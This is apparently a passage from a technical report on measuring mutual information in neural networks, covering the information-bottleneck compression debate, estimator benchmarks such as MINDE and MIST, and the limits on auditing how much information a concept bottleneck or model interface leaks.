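An auditor could apply the same method to a concept bottleneck by stitching the true concept values into the model's final module. If predictions got worse, the predicted concept scores might contain useful information that the true values lack, which is leakage. But the stitcher might also be too simple, or the final module might be unable to make the best predictions from true concepts. The auditor would have to try more flexible stitchers and retrain the final module before attributing the worse predictions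 to leakage.

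## Is the quantity defined in a deterministic network?

The dispute over sample limits rests on the assumption that the mutual information between an input and a layer has a true value worth estimating. In most trained networks, that value is either infinite or equal to the entropy of the inputs, regardless of what the network has learned. This is because these networks are deterministic. The same input always produces the same activations, so no noise obscures the differences between inputs. Researchers reached this conclusion through an argument about binning, which means sorting continuous activations into intervals and computing mutual information from the counts.

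### Fitting and compression

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that each layer L of a good classifier should keep what the input X reveals about the label Y and discard the rest. Testing this requires measuring I(X;L) and I(L;Y) for each layer at many points in training.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both in a network small enough to examine completely. Its input was 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. The input carried 0.99 bits of information about the label, which was a yes-or-no property. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and each hidden neuron applied tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

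They ran all 4,096 inputs through the network, divided each neuron's range into 30 equal intervals and replaced each activation with the number of its interval. A layer of three neurons has 27,000 possible states, and the calculation only requires counting how many inputs land in each. Because the input determines the bins, the mutual information I(X;Bin(L)) is the entropy of those counts, H(Bin(L)).

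Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated this from 50 random starts and averaged the results. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the figure for I(X;L) slowly fell. They called this second phase compression and attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of data. They also believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. If they were right, an auditor could watch an interface become narrower even though nobody designed it to.

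### The activation function and the bins

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the reply by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with the ReLU activation function instead of tanh. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With 100 bins reaching up to the largest activation seen in training, the compression phase disappeared, and Saxe and colleagues concluded that it had come from tanh. As the weights grow, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1 and so fall into the outermost bins, whereas ReLU outputs have no upper limit.

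Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review site under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and they presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators, including the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues, and still found no compression phase in their ReLU networks. They also found compression in tanh networks trained with the whole training set at every update, which counts against the explanation that random jitter in the updates causes compression.

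Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to using the same bins for every layer and epoch. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so a single scale can put nearly all of a layer's activity into the lowest bin. They instead set the boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With these bins, some ReLU networks showed compression, others showed only fitting, and in some the estimates hardly changed. The average over 50 initializations showed neither fitting nor compression clearly. A penalty on large weights produced strong compression, but only compression in the final layer was associated with higher accuracy.

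A table in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) has 20 entries for information plane studies. Six report compression, five report none and nine are mixed. Geiger argues that studies using different estimators don't really contradict each other, because their plots show different quantities under the same axis labels.

### Why the true value does not move

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the mutual information in the tanh experiment could not have changed.

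Take any two of the 4,096 inputs. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of each, and the two sums are equal only if the weights satisfy one exact equation. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. There are about 8.4 million pairs of inputs, but that is still a finite number, so with probability one no pair collides. Because tanh always increases, different sums give different outputs, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. Even a layer of two neurons gives every input its own activations. Anyone who knows the activations exactly can therefore identify the input, so H(X|L) = 0 and

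I(X;L) = H(X) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

Since the layer identifies the input, it also carries exactly as much about the label as the input does, 0.99 bits. Every layer should sit at the same point on the plot in every epoch. Training does change the weights, but it would have to land exactly on one of the exceptional settings to cause a collision. (Nikolaou and colleagues proved that ordinary training avoids such settings in standard language models.)

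For continuous inputs the result is worse. Suppose a layer's activations also have a continuous distribution, so that no exact value has positive probability. Rounding can't add information, which means that

I(X;L) ≥ I(X;Bin(L)) = H(Bin(L)) ≥ −log₂ p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the fullest bin. As the bins get narrower, p_max approaches zero and the bound grows without limit, so the mutual information is infinite. For a neuron whose output is uniform between −1 and 1, halving the interval width adds exactly 1 bit each time.

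Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, restate a more general theorem by Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger. The theorem holds for almost all weights and covers many common activation functions, as well as layers with more neurons than the input has dimensions. It doesn't cover plain ReLU, because setting negative sums to zero can destroy information.

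Computers store numbers with finite precision, so *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which keeps the mutual information finite. But if the activations still distinguish every input, the mutual information is the constant H(X) and provides no information about training.

Training an interface to be narrow raises a related problem. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) lists Amjad and Geiger's objections to using I(X;L) as a penalty in deterministic classifiers. The penalty is infinite when inputs are continuous. With discrete inputs, the training objective is piecewise constant in the weights, so small weight changes usually don't affect it and the gradient provides no direction for descent.

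### Four inputs and one neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single tanh neuron and the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, which we treat as equally likely. The neuron learns to separate 3 from the others. Its output is roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training. The table gives the four activations at four values of w, then the binned mutual information in bits for four interval widths.

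| w | Activations | Width 1 | Width 0.1 | Width 0.01 | Width 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.053, −0.033, −0.013, 0.007 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 |

The estimate is 2 bits when the four inputs fall in four different bins, 1.5 bits when two share a bin, and 0.81 bits when three do. The true value is 2 bits in every row because the four activations always differ, although the first two in the last row are only about four millionths apart.

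With bins of width 0.1, the estimate rises and then falls, as in the 2017 plots. With width 1, it never changes. With width 0.01, the only change is a late fall, and with the narrowest bins the estimate is correct throughout. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in the original network, where the curves approached a constant 8.3 nats (12 bits) as the bins narrowed.

The binned figure roughly measures how many groups of activations are far enough apart to distinguish at the chosen resolution. It is high when the activations spread out and low when they cluster. Clustering is a real effect of training, since moving inputs with the same label closer together helps a classifier. But clustering depends on the distances between activations. Multiplying every activation by ten changes those distances and can change the binned figure, while the mutual information stays the same. Geiger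 adds that a layer whose activations all shrink towards zero can produce the same fall in the binned figure as one whose activations form tight clusters.

Values computed by binning can also rise from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information. Geiger describes a network whose third hidden layer had 2 neurons and whose fourth had 12. The fourth layer's value was higher throughout training, even though its only input was the third layer's output. This happened because the wider layer had more bins to spread its inputs over.

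In wide layers, the binned value may not change at all. Goldfeld and colleagues trained an image network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used only two bins per neuron, one for negative outputs and one for positive. The binned value was close to ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer and epoch, because almost all of the 10,000 test images produced a unique pattern of signs. The distances between images showed clear clustering by digit in the last two layers, so for layers of that size the binned value does not capture even the clustering.

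### Noise that belongs to the network

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had recognized that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a deterministic function, and they suggested adding noise to address this. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron, so the next layer received only the noisy value. Two inputs whose activations differ by much less than β then become hard to distinguish, both in the network's later computation and in the investigator's measurements.

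Small amounts of noise did little harm. On MNIST, networks without noise made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5.

The investigator knows the exact shape of the noise, which makes the mutual information easier to estimate. The method works as follows.

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's activations just before it adds its own noise.
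2. Place a Gaussian of width β on each recorded point. The mixture approximates the distribution of the noisy layer, and simulation gives its entropy.
3. Hold one input fixed and run it repeatedly, with fresh noise in the earlier layers. The same procedure gives the entropy that remains when the input is known. Average this over the inputs.
4. Subtract the second entropy from the first.

Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. But the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and any good estimator of the underlying entropy needs exponentially many samples. Even for the small network from 2017, the theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the results, so the support for their published curves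 comes from that check rather than the theorem.

In the tanh network with β = 0.005, the information in the fifth layer grew until epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. Compression therefore occurs in some networks where the quantity is well defined. But when Goldfeld and colleagues used a training method that keeps neurons from saturating, compression almost vanished and accuracy rose slightly, from 97% to 98%. In the tanh network trained without this method, the loss on test data began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compression makes networks generalize.

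The noise level β affects the information much as the interval width did. In the one-neuron example, noise of 0.01 makes the information rise and then dip twice, as first one input and then another merges with its neighbour. With much larger noise, the three inputs are indistinguishable from the start and the information only rises. Unlike the interval width, though, β is a property of the network. If an investigator adds noise only for the measurement, as some estimators do, its size is as arbitrary as the interval width. Dropout, a common source of randomness, usually doesn't help either, because engineers switch it off after training.

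### Networks with few levels

Lorenzen and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by training networks with 8-bit activations. Each neuron could take at most 256 values and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. Ordinary binning rounds activations only for the analysis, while the next layer still uses the unrounded values. Because these networks compute with the rounded values themselves, counting states gives the exact mutual information for the chosen set of inputs.

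They repeated the 2017 task from 50 random starts with both tanh and ReLU. The output layer compressed in both networks, but the only hidden layer to show a compression phase was the last one in the tanh network. Each side's finding therefore held for the network it had studied. Binning alone did not explain the original effect, but the effect was not general.

Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST whose layers narrowed to two neurons. This network showed small compression phases but reached an accuracy of only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and even with 8-bit activations their mutual information stayed at its maximum throughout training. Rounding activations to 4 bits on the 2017 task lost more information but also gave a worse fit. In these experiments, the networks whose mutual information changed noticeably during training were often too small or too coarsely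 rounded to perform well.

"Exact" also means different things in the two tasks. The 4,096 binary inputs were the whole population, so the result covered every possible input. The MNIST images are a sample of all possible handwritten digits, so a maximal value shows only that no two images in that sample shared the same activations. A larger sample might contain two that do.

### Asking only about a label

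The information a layer carries about a label can't exceed the label's entropy, so it is finite even when I(X;L) is infinite. An investigator can estimate it without adding noise or rounding.

The value is also open to a simple check, because a network can't classify well without information about the classes. Geiger mentions a study that estimated about 1 bit about the digit in the last layer of an MNIST network with 96.93% accuracy. For ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, requires at least

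log₂ 10 − 0.198 − 0.0307 × log₂ 9 ≈ 3.03 bits.

Here 0.0307 is the error rate and 0.198 bits is the entropy of whether an answer is right. MNIST's digit classes are only roughly balanced, but the estimate was still about 2 bits too low.

A finite mutual information can still be uninformative, because any invertible layer holds exactly as much information about the label as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues raised the same objection to probing BERT. Comparing two such layers still requires restricting the probes used to read them.

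### Language models

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) notes that researchers had tested the two phases only in tiny networks or in special classes of model where the calculation is manageable. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to language models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2.

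They use a soft form of binning. They scale each hidden state to length one, compare it with a set of random directions, and turn the similarities into probabilities, so that each state belongs partly to many directions. They average these probabilities over all states to get one distribution, and over the states for a particular token to get another. They measure how much information the states contain about the input as the drop in entropy from the first distribution to the second, averaged over tokens and layers. They compute a corresponding measure for the text that follows.

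In OLMo2 7B, the information about the input rose and then slowly fell, and smaller models struggled to compress late in training. A related measure of how much information the states contained about preference labels correlated with benchmark performance across 47 models (r = 0.76).

These results describe the geometry of the states more than the total information in them. For each layer, the formula gives the mutual information between a token and a direction drawn at random with the calculated probabilities. This quantity is well defined, but it depends on a temperature setting that controls how concentrated each state's probabilities are on a few directions. It also ignores the length of the state, and in most of the results it treats the input as a single token of context. A correlation with benchmarks makes it useful for comparing models, but doesn't show that a model has lost the information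 in its prompt.

Direct tests suggest that models lose very little information about their prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart at the last layer, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits created no collisions either. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) instead rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. The sampled prompts produced no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Information loss therefore seems to begin at a precision coarser than 8 bits, at least for those prompts.

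For a deterministic network with invertible layers, I(X;L) is infinite or constant, which settles the mathematical part of the dispute. Whether networks compress in some other sense remains open, and the answer varies with the network and the measure. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes findings on both sides, including a 2023 analysis of the image network VGG16 that reported both phases.

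### What an auditor could claim

In the biopsy model, the tumour-grade score might also encode signs of metastasis. If the score is an ordinary 32-bit number, each of a few thousand biopsies could easily have its own value. The mutual information between biopsy and score would then be the logarithm of the number of biopsies. Because this depends only on the size of the archive, an auditor could not use it to determine whether the score encodes signs of metastasis.

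If the developers add noise to the score and leave it on in use, the auditor can report a finite amount of information for the model as it operates. That claim stops being true if someone switches the noise off. The number of samples required by the method of Goldfeld and colleagues grows exponentially with dimension, so the method is much more practical for a single score than for a wide layer.

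If the model itself rounds its score to 256 levels, the auditor can calculate the exact mutual information for the archived biopsies. The auditor must still allow for sampling error when making a claim about future patients.

Estimating only the information about metastasis requires no change to the model, because a reader's lower bound is valid whatever the score's precision. A single tumour-grade score should not reveal much more about metastasis than the true grade does. A high value would therefore be a useful warning, though not for a layer that preserves the whole image.

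Binning measures the information available to someone who sees only rounded values. If the hospital's software shows the clinician two decimal places, the right interval width is 0.01, and the binned figure measures the information the displayed score contains about the biopsy. The model's final module also receives the remaining decimals, so the binned figure could understate how much information reaches it.

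## Do newer estimators get past the sample limit?

The sample limit still applies when the mutual information is finite, either because the network adds noise or because the auditor asks only about a label. From 100,000 samples, no distribution-free lower bound can be expected to exceed about 28 nats. Several newer estimators return much larger values, and some of those values are nearly right on test problems with known answers. These estimators therefore get past the limit as guesses, but an auditor also needs to know whether that accuracy carries over to a real interface, where the true value is unknown.

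### Early tests on Gaussians and text

McAllester and Stratos tried their difference-of-entropies method on the Gaussian example with 128 coordinate pairs. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 fresh samples, or 384,000 samples in total. The distribution-free ceiling for that many samples is 30.7 nats. The table gives the estimates in nats.

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
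|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 |

These are best-case results because McAllester and Stratos chose each estimator's settings, such as learning rate and network size, to bring the final estimate as close as possible to the true value. An auditor can't do this without knowing the true value. They also report that MINE and NWJ were highly unstable, and that the larger values in the table overstate how well these two estimators usually perform.

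The difference-of-entropies method used Gaussian models, which have the right shape for these data. With logistic models, which have heavier tails, it still gave 104.16 nats. This is only weak evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model, because the test is an easy one. X is Gaussian both on its own and given Y, though narrower given Y, so a logistic curve fits equally badly in both cases and the subtraction removes the error. In real data, X given Y may have a very different shape from X alone, and then the errors may not cancel.

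For text, there was no known true value to tune towards. McAllester and Stratos estimated 54.7 bits for translation pairs and 120.3 bits for pairs of related news articles. After shuffling, the estimates were −2.6 and −2.4 bits. The shuffled results show that the method is roughly right when the true value is zero, but they don't show how large its error is at 120 bits.

### Three consistency tests

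Song and Ermon looked for errors they could detect without knowing the true value. They devised the three image checks that later researchers ran on MINDE, and applied them to InfoNCE, MINE, their own estimator (SMILE), and a generative estimator built from variational autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data). The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

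- **Independence.** With none of the image visible, the estimate should be zero. The three critic-based estimators passed and the generative one failed.
- **Data processing.** InfoNCE and SMILE did well on both collections when Song and Ermon added a redundant second copy of the image. MINE did poorly on the digits and the generative estimator on the photographs.
- **Additivity.** For two independent images, the generative estimator gave almost exactly twice its value for one. All the critics failed unless very few rows were visible, and with many rows their estimate for two images was about the same as for one.

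An estimator that has reached its ceiling would fail the additivity test in this way. The generative estimator's trouble when the true mutual information is zero is also unsurprising, because the estimator subtracts large quantities that each contain some error.

Song and Ermon also tested estimators on correlated Gaussians in 20 dimensions. A generative estimator built from normalizing flows was the most accurate, but it did poorly when they cubed every coordinate of Y, even though cubing is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Liao, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *DEMI*, saw the same reversal and explained it. The flow starts from a Gaussian, so the model is already "correctly specified" for Gaussian data, but it probably would not be for real data.

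### A benchmark with harder data

In July 2026 Foresti and colleagues published a much broader benchmark, which constructs data with known mutual information in two ways.

One construction draws pairs from a distribution whose mutual information can be calculated, then applies an invertible transformation to each variable separately. The starting distributions include Gaussians, heavy-tailed variables, variables rounded to a limited number of levels, and a channel that sends the same symbol each time it fails. For the hardest transformations, it uses normalizing flows trained to bend Gaussian data into crescents, circles or an S-shaped sheet.

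The other construction starts from real images. Each pair consists of two separate images from one randomly chosen class, such as the digit 7. If the class is unmistakable in every image and the two images share no other information, their mutual information is the entropy of the class, which is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for ten equally common digits. A second version uses two correlated brightness levels and rescales digit images to match them, which allows mutual information of up to 5 nats.

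They compared seven estimators. KSG and a related method called WKL use nearest neighbours, while MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train critics. The other two are versions of MINDE, a generative method. The conditional version adds noise only to X, and the joint version adds noise to both variables. They ran no other generative methods, so the results don't cover flows or the difference of entropies.

#### Large values in many dimensions

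For correlated Gaussians with 2 nats in every dimension, 100,000 training samples gave these average estimates over ten runs, in nats.

| Dimensions | True value | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE (conditional) | MINDE (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 31.00 | 31.81 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 99.58 | 103.14 |

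The critic-based estimators level off below 10 nats, with InfoNCE at 6.24, its ceiling for a batch of 512. KSG's estimate decreases as the dimension grows from 16 to 64, while the true value quadruples. Only MINDE's estimate keeps rising with the true value. At 64 dimensions, it is more than three times the distribution-free ceiling of 28 nats, but still about a fifth too low.

MINDE is much less reliable on other distributions. All four rows below have a true value of 128 nats and use the same 64 dimensions and 100,000 samples.

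| Distribution | MINDE (conditional) | MINDE (joint) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated Gaussian | 99.58 | 103.14 |
| Smoothed uniform | 82.42 | 34.37 |
| Log-gamma-exponential | 71.67 | 287.51 |
| Correlated uniform | 50.08 | 30.91 |

The correlated uniform data are the Gaussian data after an S-shaped function has squeezed each coordinate into the range from 0 to 1. This leaves the dependence unchanged but halves the estimate from MINDE's conditional version. Foresti and colleagues attribute the loss to the edges of the range, where the density stops abruptly and the score that MINDE has to learn becomes too steep. This is a concern for anyone auditing a soft concept bottleneck, since a very similar S-shaped function turns raw concept scores into probabilities. The raw scores and the probabilities hold the same information, but an estimator could give quite different answers for them.

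The joint version's estimate of 287.51 nats is more than double the true value. Its ten runs had a standard deviation of only about 2 nats, so repeating the measurement would not have shown an auditor that it was wrong.

#### Too few samples

Generative estimators also need more data than other estimators, and Foresti and colleagues found that they tend to overestimate when they have too little. For four-dimensional Gaussians with a true mutual information of 8 nats, the conditional version of MINDE gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 28.9 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. Over the same range, KSG's estimate rose from 3.4 to 6.6, and MINE's stayed between 6.2 and 6.8.

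Overfitting is a likely cause. A network that has memorized which x came with which y makes very confident predictions when given y, so its two scores differ greatly. MINDE squares that difference, which raises the estimate even if the confidence is unjustified. An auditor with a few hundred patient records could therefore report a very large leak that doesn't exist.

#### Low dimensions and images

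In one to three dimensions, Foresti and colleagues recommend the nearest-neighbour methods, which also need the least computation. On the log-gamma-exponential data with 8 nats of mutual information and 10,000 samples, the average error was 0.42 nats for WKL and 0.66 for KSG, compared with 0.88 for conditional MINDE and more than 2 for every critic-based estimator.

Their tables show more mixed results for Gaussians. At 3 nats MINE was more accurate than KSG (an error of 0.05 against 0.18), and at 8 nats conditional MINDE was more accurate than both nearest-neighbour methods. When Foresti and colleagues compare families of estimators, they use each family's best estimate for each test case. Choosing that estimate requires knowing the true mutual information, as did the tuning in the 2020 experiments.

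The shape of the data also affected accuracy here. At 5 nats, MINE's average error was 0.30 on plain Gaussians and 2.43 on the crescents. On the failing channel at 10 nats, even the best estimator was off by 3.6.

The image results partly reverse the ranking from the high-dimensional Gaussians. After another network compressed CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 numbers each, KSG was within 0.01 nats of the truth, and MINE and InfoNCE were within 0.03. Conditional MINDE was off by 0.07 to 0.23 nats, and joint MINDE by about 4, even for independent pairs. With 512 numbers per photograph, MINE and InfoNCE stayed within 0.05 nats, both versions of MINDE broke down numerically, and KSG was too slow to finish.

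All the estimates got worse without compression. On raw digit images with 2.3 nats of shared class information, MINE was off by 0.40 and conditional MINDE by 0.51. With 5 nats of shared brightness information, MINE was off by 2.30 and conditional MINDE by 0.93. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the critics failed completely.

Foresti and colleagues therefore advise compressing the data first, even with a neural estimator. This works in their test because paired images share only their class, which the compression preserves. In general, compression can't add information, so a perfect estimate for the compressed data is only a lower bound on the mutual information in the original data. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is leaking can't tell what the compression must preserve.

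### Where the extra reach comes from

None of this contradicts McAllester and Stratos, because MINDE's estimates carry no guarantee. An auditor who tried to create one by subtracting a margin for error would have to allow for joint MINDE's overestimates, which reached 160 nats in the benchmark. Subtracting 160 nats from a correct estimate of 128 gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

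How much mutual information MINDE can estimate depends on the assumption that the score is smooth, and the high-dimensional tests fit that assumption well. Foresti and colleagues build these tests by stacking independent components, each with 2 nats of mutual information, so the score is no steeper in 64 dimensions than in one.

In their own results, with 10,000 samples from Gaussians that share 8 nats, conditional MINDE was off by 0.12 nats in four dimensions but by an average of 1.02 nats in one to three. The four-dimensional problem was easier because each dimension held less information.

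MINDE also has difficulty when a lot of information sits in a single coordinate, because its calculation has to start from data with a small amount of noise added. In an example from the benchmark paper, two Gaussian variables have a correlation only a billionth below 1 and mutual information of 10 nats. Adding noise with a variance of 0.00001 to both variables reduces this to 5.4 nats. Starting from less noise recovers more of the information but requires more samples. In a deterministic layer, where the true value may be infinite, the estimate would depend largely on the starting noise.

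Rounding causes a similar problem, and more samples don't fix it. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, but an error of one millionth can turn it into 1, for which the mutual information is infinite.

### Thousands of neurons and one assumption

Neuroscientists face a version of the auditor's problem, and a recent solution shows unusually clearly how an estimator can handle larger systems by assuming more about them. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the activity of up to 11,523 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex reveals about which of 32 images the mouse is seeing. It classifies each neuron as active or silent, which gives 2 to the power of 11,523 possible patterns, too many to count in any recording.

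Li and colleagues assume that, for a given image, the neurons fire independently of one another. This lets them describe the whole population with one firing probability per neuron and image, or about 369,000 numbers. They can estimate each probability from repeated presentations of the image and do the rest by simulation.

1. Pick an image at random and draw a response from the fitted model.
2. Divide the probability of that response given the image by its average probability over all 32 images, and take the logarithm.
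3. Average the result over 10,000 simulated responses.
4. Repeat with smaller fractions of the recordings, and extrapolate to an unlimited amount of data.

On average, 71 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about the image, and 513 brought the information to within 1% of its maximum.

That maximum is 5 bits, or 3.5 nats, because there are 32 equally likely images. The distribution-free ceiling is already 12.8 nats for 50 samples, so it didn't limit the estimate. The assumption lets Li and colleagues handle a huge number of dimensions, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure a huge amount of mutual information.

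The estimate also describes the fitted model rather than the mouse, because the model generates the simulated responses. Li and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population with an exact solution, and the estimates matched it closely. But the artificial neurons fire independently by construction, so the test has the same weakness as testing a Gaussian model on Gaussian data. For real neurons, they compared the model's predicted correlations with the recorded ones. The model did well when the mice saw simple gratings and less well when they saw natural images, and it missed strong correlations among 53 salamander retinal neurons.

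An auditor could keep the model without relying on the assumption for a valid bound. Bayes' rule turns the firing probabilities into a reader that predicts the image from the recorded activity. Subtracting the reader's average loss on fresh recordings from 5 bits gives a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, this bound is valid however the neurons are correlated, though a bad assumption would make it looser.

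This would probably be a poor assumption for an artificial network, because units in the same layer compute their activations from the same input. Replacing one photograph of a bird species with another of the same species can change many units together.

### What a benchmark tells an auditor

MIST, the estimator that learns from simulated datasets, gives the most direct evidence about transfer, because Gritsai and colleagues tested it on families of distributions both inside and outside its training data. With 300 to 500 samples, its mean squared error was 0.28 on families in its training data and 8.8 on new ones, so a typical error grew from about half a nat to 3 nats. It still did better than KSG, whose mean squared errors on the same two groups were 27 and 43.

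MIST's uncertainty estimates also transferred badly to new families. The version that predicts a range set its upper limit below the true value in 4.3% of familiar cases and 27.5% of new ones. It set its lower limit above the true value in 9.6% of familiar cases and 15.8% of new ones. The new families came from the same software library as the old ones, so real activations could differ more from the training data. MIST also failed Song and Ermon's data-processing and additivity tests. Its built-in check for unfamiliar data helps somewhat, because a dataset's distance from the training data had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss of accuracy.

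Benchmark accuracy is therefore evidence that an estimator will do well if the interface resembles the test. An auditor can make the resemblance closer by building a test from the interface's own activations, and could use Foresti and colleagues' pairing method to do it. The auditor runs photographs through the network and pairs the activations of different photographs from the same class. If the activations identify the class, the mutual information of the pairs equals the entropy of the class, so the auditor can check the estimate against it. This would expose an estimator that fails because of the shape of the activations. But it can't test the estimator on the dependence the auditor wants to measure, and it only covers mutual information up to the entropy of the classes.

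The auditor can also check the estimate without knowing the true value, by applying invertible recodings to the interface, such as switching between raw scores and probabilities, and seeing whether the estimate changes. In the benchmark, this would have revealed the gap between 100 and 50 nats.

Agreement between estimators and stability as the sample grows are weaker evidence of accuracy. In 64 dimensions, the two versions of MINDE agreed to within 4 nats on the Gaussian data, but both were about 25 nats too low. On four-dimensional correlated uniform data, where the true value was 8 nats, conditional MINDE seemed to have converged on a value that was too low, giving 7.27 nats from about 32,000 samples and 7.25 from 100,000.

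There is most reason to trust an estimator when the mutual information is small and the relevant information is easy to read, as with the compressed photographs. Many concept audits meet these conditions because they concern a diagnosis or a class label. But if the auditor knows how common each label is, a probe already gives a lower bound with a guarantee. Estimators would be most useful when the mutual information is large and the source's entropy is unknown, but there the benchmark's best methods were often wrong by tens of nats.

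## Can anyone show that little information crosses?

A developer who calls a bottleneck narrow is claiming that the mutual information lies below some number. Supporting that claim requires an upper bound, not just a small estimate. An estimator can return a value near zero because two variables are nearly independent or because it failed to detect their dependence. For most interfaces, an auditor can't tell which from samples alone.

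### A table that samples can't reveal

Suppose an interface consists of three 16-bit numbers and all 2^48 possible values are equally likely. The auditor wants to know how much the interface reveals about a 20-bit secret.

In the harmless case, the secret is independent of the interface, so the mutual information is zero. In the harmful case, a fixed table lists the secret for every interface value. Anyone who has the table can look up the secret from the interface value, so the mutual information equals the secret's full entropy. If the table was originally filled with random 20-bit numbers, that entropy is almost exactly 20 bits.

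The auditor collects a million samples, each containing an interface value and a secret. If no interface value repeats, each sample uses a different entry of the table. The entries are independent random numbers, so the auditor's data have exactly the same distribution as in the harmless case. A million samples contain about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and the interface values in each pair match with probability 1 in 2^48, so the chance of any repeat is about 0.2%.

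Suppose the auditor has a distribution-free upper bound, meaning a rule that, for any distribution, returns a number at or above the true mutual information in at least 95% of runs.

1. For almost any table, the rule must return about 20 bits or more in at least 95% of runs.
2. The same is true on average over all the tables that someone could have drawn.
3. Averaged over tables, the data differ from harmless data only when an interface value repeats, which happens in 0.2% of runs.
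4. On harmless data, the rule must therefore also return about 20 bits or more in at least 94.8% of runs.

The auditor could have written down 20 bits without collecting any data, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the secret.

The argument works until repeats become likely, which takes a number of samples close to the square root of the number of interface values.

| Interface | Possible values | Samples for an even chance of a repeat |
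|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit number | 256 | about 20 |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 77,000 |
| Three 16-bit numbers | 2.8 × 10^14 | 20 million |
| 112 yes-or-no attributes | 5.2 × 10^33 | 8 × 10^16 |

Real interfaces use some values more often than others, so repeats come sooner than the table suggests. But even with a single 32-bit tumour-grade score, a hospital with 5,000 biopsies would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing a repeat if all the score's values were equally likely.

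A repeated interface value is very informative when it occurs. If the interface value determines the secret, two samples with the same value have the same secret, whereas independent secrets would match about once in a million times. One repeat with two different secrets therefore rules out a table that always applies. It doesn't rule out a table that applies to one sample in ten, and the auditor would need many more repeats to detect such a table.

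### Related results in statistics

Statisticians have proved several versions of this. Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, measured dependence by the squared difference between the joint density and the density under independence. They proved that, for continuous data and any small enough amount of dependence, every valid test misses some distribution with that amount. A valid test rarely raises a false alarm when the variables are independent, and it misses a distribution if its chance of detecting the dependence is hardly above its false alarm rate.

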